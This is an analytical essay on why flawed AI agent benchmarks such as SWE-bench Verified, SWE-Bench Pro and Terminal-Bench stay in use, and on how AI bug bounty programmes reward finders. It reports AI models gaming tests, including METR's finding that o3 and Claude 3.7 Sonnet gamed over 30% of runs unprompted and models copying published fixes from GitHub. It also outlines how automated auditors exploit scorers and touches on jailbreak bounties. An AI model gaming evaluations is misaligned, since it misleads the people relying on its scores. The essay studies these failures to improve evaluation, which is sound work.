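Inexploitability is always relative to a particular resource. A benchmark can be very easy to exploit for points and still offer nothing to someone who wants to correct it. If the participation condition fails, the absence of published complaints is weak evidence that the benchmark works.

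Yudkowsky's account also suggests why a few public-spirited volunteers may not be enough. In his simple model of academic research, researchers want citations and grant-makers want prestige. If the grant-makers instead wanted to fund the best projects, one altruistic researcher could take up a neglected project and get it funded. But because both groups want something else, an altruist in either group has no partner in the other. Likewise, a volunteer may find a benchmark flaw for free, but a maintainer still needs the time and a reason to fix it.

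But he warns that anyone can invent a story like this about almost any institution. An account based on finders' incentives is useful only if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

### Two predictions

**If the theory is right, flaws that others can verify quickly will be corrected first.** Like a trader who prefers bonds to shares, a finder has reason to prefer flaws that are simple to demonstrate, because they take less work to report and are harder for the recipient to reject. One example is an exploit that earns full marks without solving any tasks. A claim that a benchmark measures the wrong skill is harder to verify, and people could still be arguing about it after the benchmark has fallen out of use. The prediction would fail if maintainers dealt with both kinds of complaint equally fast.

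Any test of this has to allow for the difficulty of the repair, because a flaw that is easy to demonstrate can be very hard to remove. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks they had audited, the patches blocked nearly all the original exploits. But when the auditor searched again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The other benchmarks had to be redesigned, for example because the agent under test and the scoring program ran in the same place.

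**Corrections will probably come mostly from people and organisations with their own money and an established reputation, once the flaw harms them.** Shleifer and Vishny contrasted traders who invest their own money, and so can act on expected returns, with traders who depend on how investors react to past results. A large developer or an established research group can similarly pay for a long search without having to justify every week in which it finds nothing. It also has less to fear from offending people, and maintainers are more likely to read its reports.

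Terminal-Bench gives this prediction some support. Z.ai had the money to make its own corrections, and it sells models whose scores the defective tasks could have lowered. The later and larger repair came from university researchers, led by a co-author of the original benchmark, who had standing but no obvious loss to avoid. Reports from the public also led to repairs of five more tasks. The prediction would be doubtful if unpaid outsiders turned out to make most corrections, or if developers were just as quick to correct flaws that raised their own scores.

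### Other explanations

Besides poor rewards for finders, flaws may persist because a valid benchmark is a public good, which everyone can use, including those who pay nothing toward its upkeep. Economists would probably suggest this explanation first. Esposito and Zhang prove a version of it in a model where a private producer receives only a fraction $\alpha$ of the value that validity creates for society, and therefore invests less in validity than would be best for society. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, the producer would stop spending when one more dollar would still bring society ten dollars of benefit.

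This explanation is compatible with the participation condition and helps explain why awards are low or absent, but the two predict different effects of funding. If the only problem is that nobody pays for upkeep, a large enough grant to the maintainer should solve it. But if finders also face rejected reports and career damage, some flaws should persist even in well-funded evaluations.

Some flaws must persist because nobody has noticed them, and Eriksson and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" in their list of problems with benchmarking. But ignorance can't explain why flaws persist after they become public. Within months of Terminal-Bench 2.0's release, its public trackers contained more than 50 open reports of defective tasks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that benchmarks do not seem to have become less important as awareness of their limitations has grown, which it attributes partly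 to the lack of a better alternative.

Maintainers may also leave a known flaw alone to keep scores comparable. Once they change a task, new models' scores are no longer quite comparable with old ones. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests how well agents use a computer, puts corrections into a new release and tells readers to compare results only within the same release. That keeps comparisons fair, but somebody has to rerun the older models. If comparability is the main obstacle, maintainers should save up repairs for new releases, and paying finders more would mostly lengthen the list of unrepaired flaws.

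Finally, a flaw may be too small to be worth correcting. If a defect raises every model's score by the same amount, the ranking is still right. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents before and after repairing Terminal-Bench and found that the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Readers who only want to know which agents are strong and which are weak therefore have good reason not to worry. Anyone choosing between close competitors has more reason for concern, because some agents moved up to three places and individual scores shifted by up to 12 percentage points. These figures also come from agents that were mostly trying to do the tasks, and a developer who used the kind of exploit that Wang and colleagues found could move a weak model to the top of the ranking.

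## Benchmarks: why broken tests stay in use

Wang and colleagues got their near-perfect scores without solving a task by using BenchJack, an automated auditor that they published in May 2026. They ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing, desktop computing and similar work, and it found 219 separate flaws. It got near-perfect scores on every benchmark except AgentBench, whose tasks vary so much that one exploit worked on a whole group of them but not on the rest.

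### What BenchJack found

BenchJack first maps how a benchmark runs and where an agent's output reaches the scoring program. It then looks for eight recurring kinds of flaw, such as answers left where the agent can read them. Finally, it writes an exploit and keeps improving it. The exploit must follow the benchmark's official procedure and can use only what a model under test could see and do, so a real agent could get the same score the same way.

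Most of the flaws affected either a single task or an entire benchmark. The many single-task flaws barely changed the score that an exploit could reach. The damage came from a few flaws in basic design. Most often, the agent shared an environment with the scoring program, or the scoring program accepted results that the agent could alter.

That is why so many of the patches failed when BenchJack searched again, leaving SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench still easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues describe flaws like these as design choices that somebody has to undo rather than bugs to patch. Patching one exploit is like correcting one altered mark while students can still write on their own mark sheets.

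AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro had safer designs, and Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair on these four. After three rounds, exploits worked on fewer than 10% of the tasks, and on none in WebArena and OSWorld. The zeros mean only that BenchJack found no more exploits. The same coding agent, Claude Code, both attacked and patched the benchmarks, so a different attacker might find flaws that it missed in both roles.

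An exploit also doesn't prove that published scores are inflated, but some have been. The model IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, and Wang and colleagues report that it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the original fixes, which were still in the test environment. METR found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed more than 30% of its evaluation runs without being told to.

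Some of these flaws are easy to detect before release. Wang and colleagues' checklist includes running an agent that submits empty answers, since any points it earns reveal a flaw. But careful preparation may not be enough. Buchanan and colleagues report that Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated review and exploit testing before its release. BenchJack still beat almost all of its tasks.

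### How SWE-bench Verified fell out of favour

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-documented case of a flawed benchmark staying in use. In each task, a model receives a real problem report from an open-source Python project and must write a fix. The benchmark then runs tests, hidden from the model, that the project's programmers wrote for the original fix.

These tests were written to check one particular fix, so they can reject a different fix that works equally well. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers adopted it as a standard measure of programming ability. It still had known faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, and Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that SWE-bench's tests often passed fixes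 that did not solve the problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts at each. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test required a function name that was not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

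OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that was not in the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

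The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, but that is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. It audited tasks that a model often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that lower scores by rejecting correct work than tests that raise scores by accepting bad work, which a model tends to pass. The contamination check partly made up for this and found contamination in OpenAI's own model.

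OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI had found much less contamination in Pro than in Verified, but it had not yet audited Pro's tasks as it had Verified's.

### How long the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro lasted

The first warning came a day later, on 24 February, when an independent auditor published a review of 100 random Pro tasks and urged people not to switch. Many tests hardly checked the requested feature, and one expected the wrong answer. In the discussion that followed, a second auditor said they had checked the whole public set and found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. They had also reported the problem in the benchmark's public repository after OpenAI's recommendation, and said that nobody replied.

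By April the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, was tracking Pro scores on its public dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explained that agents could look up the original fix in the project's history or online. CAIS closed both routes in its own copy of the benchmark and offered its repairs to the software framework it used to run the tests, but warned that the framework's official copy might remain unpatched. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original SWE-bench also leaked fixes through the project history, so Pro inherited a known flaw.

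In May a start-up called Datacurve launched a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, along with an audit of Pro. It ran ten model set-ups three times each on 30 random Pro tasks and had an AI judge decide whether each solution worked. VentureBeat reported that Pro's tests rejected 24% of the solutions judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. Datacurve also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied the answer in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Datacurve had an interest in making Pro look bad, and no human checked the judge's verdicts, but the company published its data and the agents' full records so that others could check them.

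Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, included a hard subset of Pro in the first version of its Coding Agent Index in May. It removed Pro in June, according to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. It did so because some models had copied solutions from the project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

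In July, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) to be broken, while panels of five engineers per task judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI put the share at about 30% in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A week later, the software company Faros AI published *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*. If its claim is right, at least one more organisation had evidence of the flaws before OpenAI's audit.

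Scale AI's own repair, the version that Dan and colleagues describe, appeared in October, about eight months after the first public warning.

### What an 80.3% score implies

By the time of OpenAI's July audit, the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is higher than any model could have scored by solving only the sound tasks. If a share $b$ of tasks is broken and a model passes a share $s$ of all tasks, the share of all tasks that are both broken and passed is at least

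$$s + b - 1$$

With $s = 0.803$ and $b = 0.274$, this comes to 7.7% of the benchmark, or 56 tasks. The engineers' higher estimate of $b$ gives 14.4%, or 105 tasks.

Some of these passes have an innocent explanation. When a task is broken because its tests are weak, an incomplete solution can pass, but so will a good one. The table below therefore counts every task whose main fault was weak tests as passed, and shows how many other broken tasks the model must also have passed.

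| | AI-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks broken mainly by weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest possible passes on other broken tasks | 26 | 36 |

So the top model must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose instructions were misleading or incomplete, or whose tests were too strict. It could have inferred the tests' requirements from the style of the surrounding code, memorized the original fix during training, or looked the fix up.

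Models looked up the fix often enough to explain these passes. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied the published solution from GitHub, a website for sharing code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks. They also cite a separate repair of Pro, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Neither figure proves that the model with the 80.3% score cheated. But tests that fail good work lower a score and leaks that reward copying raise it, so a total can look believable when many of the results behind it are wrong.

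### Who corrected SWE-Bench Pro, and what they gained

| When (2026) | Who | What they did | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Independent auditor | Published a review of 100 tasks | Reputation at most |
| By April | CAIS | Repaired its own copy | Reliable figures for its dashboard |
| May | Datacurve | Published an audit | Users for its rival benchmark |
| June | Artificial Analysis | Dropped Pro from its index | A ranking that customers trust |
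| July | OpenAI | Audited Pro and withdrew its advice | Better evidence for release decisions, and less weight on a test where its models did badly |
| October | Scale AI | Repaired or removed 480 tasks | Continued use of its benchmark |

Datacurve gained most directly. It had criticised Pro, and Artificial Analysis then replaced Pro with Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE. A competitor can profit when people stop trusting a benchmark, even though nobody can sell its score short. The gain didn't last long, because Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE in October.

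OpenAI benefited from the June change too. Its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the index's version of Pro but between 64 and 84 on other tests. The Decoder reported that without Pro, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and one point behind Claude Code with Fable 5. Part of that rise may reflect real differences between the benchmarks, as DeepSWE's tasks are longer and come with shorter instructions. OpenAI's July audit came after this change and meant admitting that the company's advice from five months earlier was wrong, so self-interest does not fully explain the audit.

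These events mostly fit the prediction that corrections come from organisations with money, standing and something to lose. But the first accurate public warning came from an individual with no apparent stake. This person found the flaws quickly and with few resources, but getting anyone with influence over the benchmark to act took months. In the participation condition, the chance of finding a flaw, $f$, was high, and the chance that the recipient would accept the report, $a$, was close to zero.

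Repairing the benchmark was not especially expensive. Scale AI's 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours on it, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final audits flagged. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, their work would cost about $40,000, plus staff time and the cost of running the models. By the estimate cited earlier, OpenAI spent several times as much on computing to get one high benchmark score.

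Under the rules, the engineers could add a missing requirement to the instructions, but they usually discarded a task if its tests were at fault. A second engineer, who had never seen the original, then had to solve the task using only the new instructions. The final version has 642 tasks. It copies each agent's work into a clean environment before scoring it, which separates the agent from the scorer, as Wang and colleagues had recommended in May.

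Of the 480 Pro tasks that were repaired or removed, 223 had no task-specific changes except to their grading files, such as running fewer irrelevant tests. The other 257 are 35% of the benchmark, close to the engineers' figure of 34.1% in OpenAI's audit. Counting all 480 makes Pro sound twice as bad as OpenAI's estimate did.

The repair came late in the benchmark's useful life. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested solves 87.2%. They argue that the benchmark can still distinguish weaker systems, and they offer 51 hard tasks on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. But when leading models can solve nearly all of a benchmark within about a year, its maintainer has little time to benefit from repairing it.

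### Who pays for upkeep

Benchmarks need repairs even if nobody made a mistake when building them. In 43% of the Terminal-Bench tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, the problem was a change outside the benchmark, such as in a software package or web page the task relied on. They call the growing backlog of such defects "maintenance debt". Some flaws also stay hidden until models become good enough to find a valid solution that the tests reject.

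Researchers usually get much more credit for publishing a benchmark than for maintaining it. In Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo says that when his team offered to help benchmark owners find faulty questions, most agreed that better measurement was needed but were often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. The article calls the usual practice "publish-and-forget".

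*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to find faulty questions that comes from the study of school and psychological tests. The method uses models' past answers to flag questions with unusual results, such as ones that surprisingly many models get wrong. A language model then explains what might be wrong with each question, and a person decides whether it is faulty. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. One benchmark had marked "$5.00" as wrong because the expected answer was "$5". In another example, correcting the questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

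Other automated methods also work fairly well. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its tool found 14 of 21 issues that practitioners had independently fixed, or 17 counting partial matches. Buchanan and colleagues' system caught 71% of the tasks included in the Terminal-Bench repair, although it had helped choose which tasks to repair.

As these tools make flaws easier to find, judging and repairing them becomes the main obstacle. About 43% of the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues' system flagged did not end up in the repair, and 43 of the 200 tasks flagged in Pro's final audits needed no change. Some of the proposed fixes for Terminal-Bench only hid the symptom, for instance by loosening a test until it accepted the disputed answer. A maintainer has to check every flag and proposed fix, so if nobody pays for that time, better search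 tools will mostly lengthen the queue of unchecked reports. Paying finders more would have the same effect unless some of the money went to maintainers.

### Keeping scores comparable

Repairing a benchmark makes its old scores harder to compare with new ones, but this need not prevent corrections. Artificial Analysis, for example, published eight versions of its Coding Agent Index between May and November 2026, changing benchmarks, scoring rules or both. Since August, it has given a score of zero to Terminal-Bench runs in which the agent gamed the test.

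In November it adopted a version of Terminal-Bench with better scoring programs but the same tasks. It didn't have to run every agent again, because it could apply the new scoring to the agents' saved work. Flaws in scoring are therefore much easier to correct than flaws in the instructions, since an agent given different instructions has to do the task again.

Changes to time limits are another source of confusion. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired Terminal-Bench ended because the agent ran out of time. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's scores differed by 20 percentage points between two sets of surrounding software. Giving the agent more time closed the gap, so it was mostly a difference in speed. Extending the limit gives a better measure of whether an agent can do the work at all, but scores from before and after the change don't measure the same thing.

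Comparability probably matters more to developers, who like to show a new model beating an old one on a familiar test. This preference may help explain why SWE-bench Verified stayed in their announcements for 18 months, but it does not explain the delay with Pro, which had a much shorter history.

### Developers who gain from high scores

Chatbot Arena shows how a benchmark's rules can favour large developers. People on the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a ranking that companies advertise and some people bet on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

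Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differed in quality, part of the top version's lead would be real.

The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely available weights received less than a third combined. This data helps developers train models to win votes there.

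The site's operator, LMArena, disputed some of the study's figures and its simulations. It said that all developers were welcome to submit models, and that a company was not treated unfairly just because a competitor chose to run more tests. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about access, though a small developer is unlikely to have 27 versions to test. But equal access does not remove the statistical problem, because the best of many scores is too high on average even when every developer can pick its best. Counting only votes cast after a model's release would remove that bias, but not the advantage of having more data.

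### Private test sets

Keeping the questions secret is an obvious way to stop models from memorising or looking up answers, and SWE-Bench Pro did this in part. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 731 of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks as public, 858 as held back and 276 as taken from private companies' code. All the outside audits described above covered the public tasks. Outsiders cannot check whether the other 1,134 are better or worse.

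*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, gives a mathematical argument for keeping tests secret. It models a developer who trains for whatever an evaluator is likely to test. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that leaves out some important tasks, the developer has no reason to improve at them. If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random from a hidden set, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might come up.

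But each round of testing reveals something about the hidden set. Suppose that there are $N$ possible tasks, that the evaluator reveals $k$ of them in each round, and that the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter to society. After $t$ rounds, the loss to society from the developer's narrower training is at most

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + N}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. The loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, so the formula guarantees something only while $kt$ is less than a third of $N$. With 3,000 possible tasks and 100 revealed per round, the guarantee runs out after ten rounds.

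Revealing fewer tasks would make the guarantee last longer but the scores less reliable. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, an average of 100 results has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Halving that error takes 400 tasks per round, and the guarantee would then last two and a half rounds. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task, so a private benchmark needs continual upkeep too.

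Testing a commercial model can also leak the questions, since the evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's computers. Secrecy also requires readers to trust the organisation that holds the questions, which may sell services to the companies it ranks. VentureBeat pointed out that Scale AI sells evaluation services to the laboratories whose models appear on its leaderboards.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which evaluators keep the questions and answers private but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their example is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its administrators keep the current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

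This would help readers judge whether a benchmark measures the right skill, but it would not have revealed most of the flaws in Pro, which were mistakes in individual instructions and tests. The SAT also has outside specialists who monitor how its questions perform, and a private AI benchmark would need something similar, such as a few independent auditors with access to the questions. The need is growing, because the Coding Agent Index now includes 132 unreleased tasks designed by Cognition, which sells a coding agent.

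### How the predictions and rival explanations hold up

The evidence is mixed for the first prediction, that flaws others can verify quickly would be corrected first. In Pro, the leak of original fixes was easy to demonstrate from the agents' own records. CAIS patched the leak within about two months of OpenAI's recommendation, and Artificial Analysis gave it as the reason for dropping Pro, whereas faulty instructions and tests were not repaired until October. But the test that expected a wrong answer was also easy to verify, and the public warning about it in February brought no quick repair, so easy verification is not enough unless whoever receives the report is willing to check it.

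Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, supports the prediction more clearly. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that a team checked all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 and revising 1,143, which raised the average score of eight models by 7 to 10 percentage points. It was too hard to establish whether the other 689, more than a quarter of the benchmark, were sound, so the team published them as uncertain for others to work on.

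Scale AI may have delayed repairing Pro because it would have paid the whole cost of an early repair, while most of the benefit would have gone to the people who relied on the scores. Lack of money is a weaker explanation, since the company could afford the repair. It had a stronger reason to act once Artificial Analysis and OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark. For academic benchmarks with no company behind them, a shortage of money and time may be enough to explain a delay.

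Ignorance of flaws accounts for more of their persistence than the public record first suggests. OpenAI's reviewers missed many flaws in SWE-bench Verified in 2024 even though three engineers looked at every task, and OpenAI says newer models have made such flaws much easier to detect. But ignorance can't explain why SWE-bench Pro went unrepaired from February to October. Its flaws were also large enough to matter, since they changed well over a hundred results for a single model.

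## Bug bounties: how payment rules decide which flaws get reported

The auditor who first warned about SWE-Bench Pro had no offer of payment and no promise that anyone in control of the benchmark would read the warning. A bug bounty offers finders both. But the company that receives the reports also writes the rules, and it can pay $100,000 for one flaw and nothing for another that is perhaps just as harmful.

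### How each rule changes the reward

A report first has to fall within the programme's scope. Anthropic runs its security bounty on HackerOne, and the rules it published in May 2026 cover flaws in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are out of scope. People can email these to the company, but this bounty doesn't pay for them. Under these rules, a finder who works for money therefore has no reason to look for a jailbreak, however much damage it might do.

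Google also left jailbreaks out when it launched its AI bounty. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same is difficult. That would be true even if everyone agreed that jailbreaks were dangerous, so the exclusion partly reflects how hard it is to judge reports.

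Anthropic requires reports within scope to include a working proof of concept, which demonstrates that an attack succeeds. It may reject theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools. Preparing a proof takes more work but makes a report more likely to be accepted.

Some standards of proof also exclude real dangers. OpenAI requires that an attack on a user's agent work at least half the time. An attack that works 30% of the time falls short, but an attacker who can make five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker can put the same text in front of thousands of people's agents, even an attack that succeeds much less often could do a lot of harm.

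The next check is for duplicates. Anthropic pays only for the first report it can fully reproduce, and it pays one award for several flaws with the same cause. A report can also count as a duplicate if the company's own engineers already know of the flaw. While Anthropic was working on a broad fix for bypasses of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, it warned that it would probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. Without a warning like this, finders can't tell what the company already knows.

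Paying only the first finder matters most when many people are looking for the same thing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, which here meant a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biosafety questions. Suppose that $n$ finders enter, that each has a chance $p$ of succeeding, and that each successful finder is equally likely to be first. If the award is $R$, each finder can expect

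$$\frac{R\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)}{n}$$

With $R$ at $25,000 and $p$ at 0.2, a lone finder can expect $5,000, while each of twenty finders can expect about $1,240. If OpenAI instead paid in full for every different jailbreak, each of the twenty could still expect $5,000. OpenAI would pay $100,000 on average for four jailbreaks, compared with a little under $25,000 for one. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is closer to the second design, offering up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak.

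The company then decides how serious the flaw is. At Google, the maximum award depends on the type of flaw and the importance of the product. SecurityWeek reports a top award of $15,000 for an attack that steals sensitive data from a flagship or standard product, and $10,000 for the same attack on a less important one. If searching either product took the same effort, a finder would choose the less important one only if they were at least 1.5 times as likely to find a flaw there.

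Awards for new features also affect when people report flaws. Anthropic treats a preview or beta product as "non-core" for a month after release, which presumably lowers the award while the product is least tested. Someone who finds a flaw in the second week might earn more by waiting until the month is over, provided nobody else reports it first. OpenAI, by contrast, plans short campaigns that pay extra to people who test newly launched features (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

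Finders may also hold back a report if they expect awards to rise. When OpenAI raised its awards in November 2026, it applied the new rates to reports still waiting for a decision and topped up awards from the previous 30 days. If finders expect it to do this again, they have less to lose by reporting early.

A finder must reveal the flaw before learning what the company will pay. Anthropic forbids finders from making disclosure conditional on payment, a sensible protection against extortion. But this leaves the finder in much the same position as the trader in Kondo and Papanikolaou's model, who has to reveal a mispricing to a bank before the bank agrees to fund the trade. The company can use the information whatever it pays, and its need for future reports is the main thing that stops it from underpaying.

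### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pay for

The largest awards are for conventional security flaws. OpenAI's base award for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT is up to $30,000, or up to $100,000 in exceptional cases. Bonuses for a good report and for loyalty can bring the total to $172,000. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum award of $7,500 for OpenAI's public safety bounty. Someone with the skills to find both kinds of flaw would usually have good reason to look for security flaws, unless safety flaws were much easier to find.

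Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google's top award in October 2025 was $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers for good reports. By then, Google had paid finders more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products under an older programme. OpenAI's maximum for a single flaw is now 40% of that total.

| Programme | Main targets | Top award | Can finders publish? |
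|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Not stated in the May 2026 rules | Yes, after written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in its software | $172,000 with bonuses | Yes, with conditions |
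| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account restrictions | $7,500 | Not stated in the launch announcement |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biosafety challenge | $50,000 | No, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI products (2025) | Attacks that change a victim's account or steal data | $30,000 with multipliers | Yes, with conditions |

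These programmes usually pay nothing for a jailbreak that works on only some questions, or for one outside biology and the other subjects that private programmes have chosen. None of them lists benchmark flaws as a target, so people who find those still have to work for reputation or persuade somebody else to pay.

Bounties for universal jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early round and up to $25,000 in a later one, and now offers up to $35,000. OpenAI doubled its award from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. Better safeguards may have made these jailbreaks harder to find, so finders need more money to keep looking. The companies may also have become more worried about biological misuse. The size of the awards isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

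The biology programmes also take away much of the reputation finders could otherwise earn. Anthropic's participants may say they took part but can't describe any jailbreak, even a repaired one, without permission. There is a good case for this secrecy, since a jailbreak that no longer works on one model may still work on another. But finders can't use the work to impress employers, so the money has to make up for the lost publicity. The public also can't learn how many such jailbreaks the programme has found or how long each took to repair.

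### Lawsuits and closed accounts

People who test a company's systems for flaws risk being sued or losing their accounts. Even a small risk can outweigh a small award. For example, a 1% chance of a $50,000 legal bill would have an expected cost of $500, five times the $100 that Anthropic may pay for a report that only leads to a change in its documentation.

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. In its 2026 rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows them. But it alone decides whether the finder acted in good faith, and the promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems the test affected. The promise doesn't mention accounts, so Anthropic could presumably close a tester's account without breaking the promise. The programme excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear how much protection someone would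 have when independently testing the model's safeguards.

People accepted into Anthropic's model safety programme are better off, because they get free access to a version of the model for authorised attacks. But they have to apply first, and Anthropic chooses whom to admit.

In a July 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI offered a legal safe harbour for research on model problems but no payment for reporting them. That protection could be enough for an academic who wants to publish, but a freelance researcher would still have little reason to do the work.

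HackerOne records whether a programme has adopted its "gold standard" safe harbour and, in a separate field, whether it has adopted an AI safe harbour. It lists the gold standard but no AI safe harbour for the disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed in May, and neither for the new bounty. The new bounty's rules contain their own safe harbour, so finders may not have lost protection, but they can't assume that the standard terms apply.

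No company can promise immunity from laws that apply regardless of intent. For example, someone testing an image generator might receive sexual images of children and commit a crime by keeping or sending them as evidence. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only one gave guidance on such material.

### Do higher awards bring in more reports?

Larger awards seem to bring in only slightly more reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, used HackerOne data to estimate that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to award size is between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median. At that elasticity, a 10% higher award brings in only 1% to 2% more valid reports.

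If the same elasticity held for a larger change, doubling the award would increase valid reports by about 7% to 15%. A programme that paid $1,000 for each of 100 reports would then pay $2,000 for each of 107 to 115. Its spending would rise from $100,000 to between $214,000 and $230,000. Each additional report would cost roughly $9,000 to $16,000, because most of the extra money would go to people who would have reported their flaws anyway.

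But counting reports may miss much of what higher awards achieve. Google's higher awards in 2024, for example, brought in more reports of high-value bugs. A company might reasonably pay $16,000 for an extra report of a serious flaw, but not of a minor one. Raising only the top awards is therefore probably a better use of money than raising all of them.

A programme also has to compete for finders. Maillart and colleagues found that newer programmes tend to draw them away from older ones. OpenAI's new loyalty scheme has five tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones, and may persuade some experienced finders to stay. OpenAI also runs campaigns for new features, which give them something new to search.

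Bounties can benefit companies in ways that don't necessarily make their products safer. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a software vendor, the ethical hackers it invites and malicious hackers. Higher awards make the ethical hackers work harder, so they are more likely to find a severe flaw first. The vendor's expected profit rises, and it releases its software earlier, with more potential flaws. The best number of ethical hackers to invite grows with the expected number of malicious ones but stays below it.

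These results come from a mathematical model, not observations of real companies, but they suggest caution in judging a bounty programme by the number of good reports it receives. A company that receives many may have an effective programme, or it may have relied on the programme to replace some of the testing it should have done before release.

### The rise and fall of curl's bounty

The open-source project curl has published unusually detailed accounts of what happened when AI made it easy to produce bug reports. Curl makes a program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Curl is not an AI system, but any bounty could have the problem its maintainers face.

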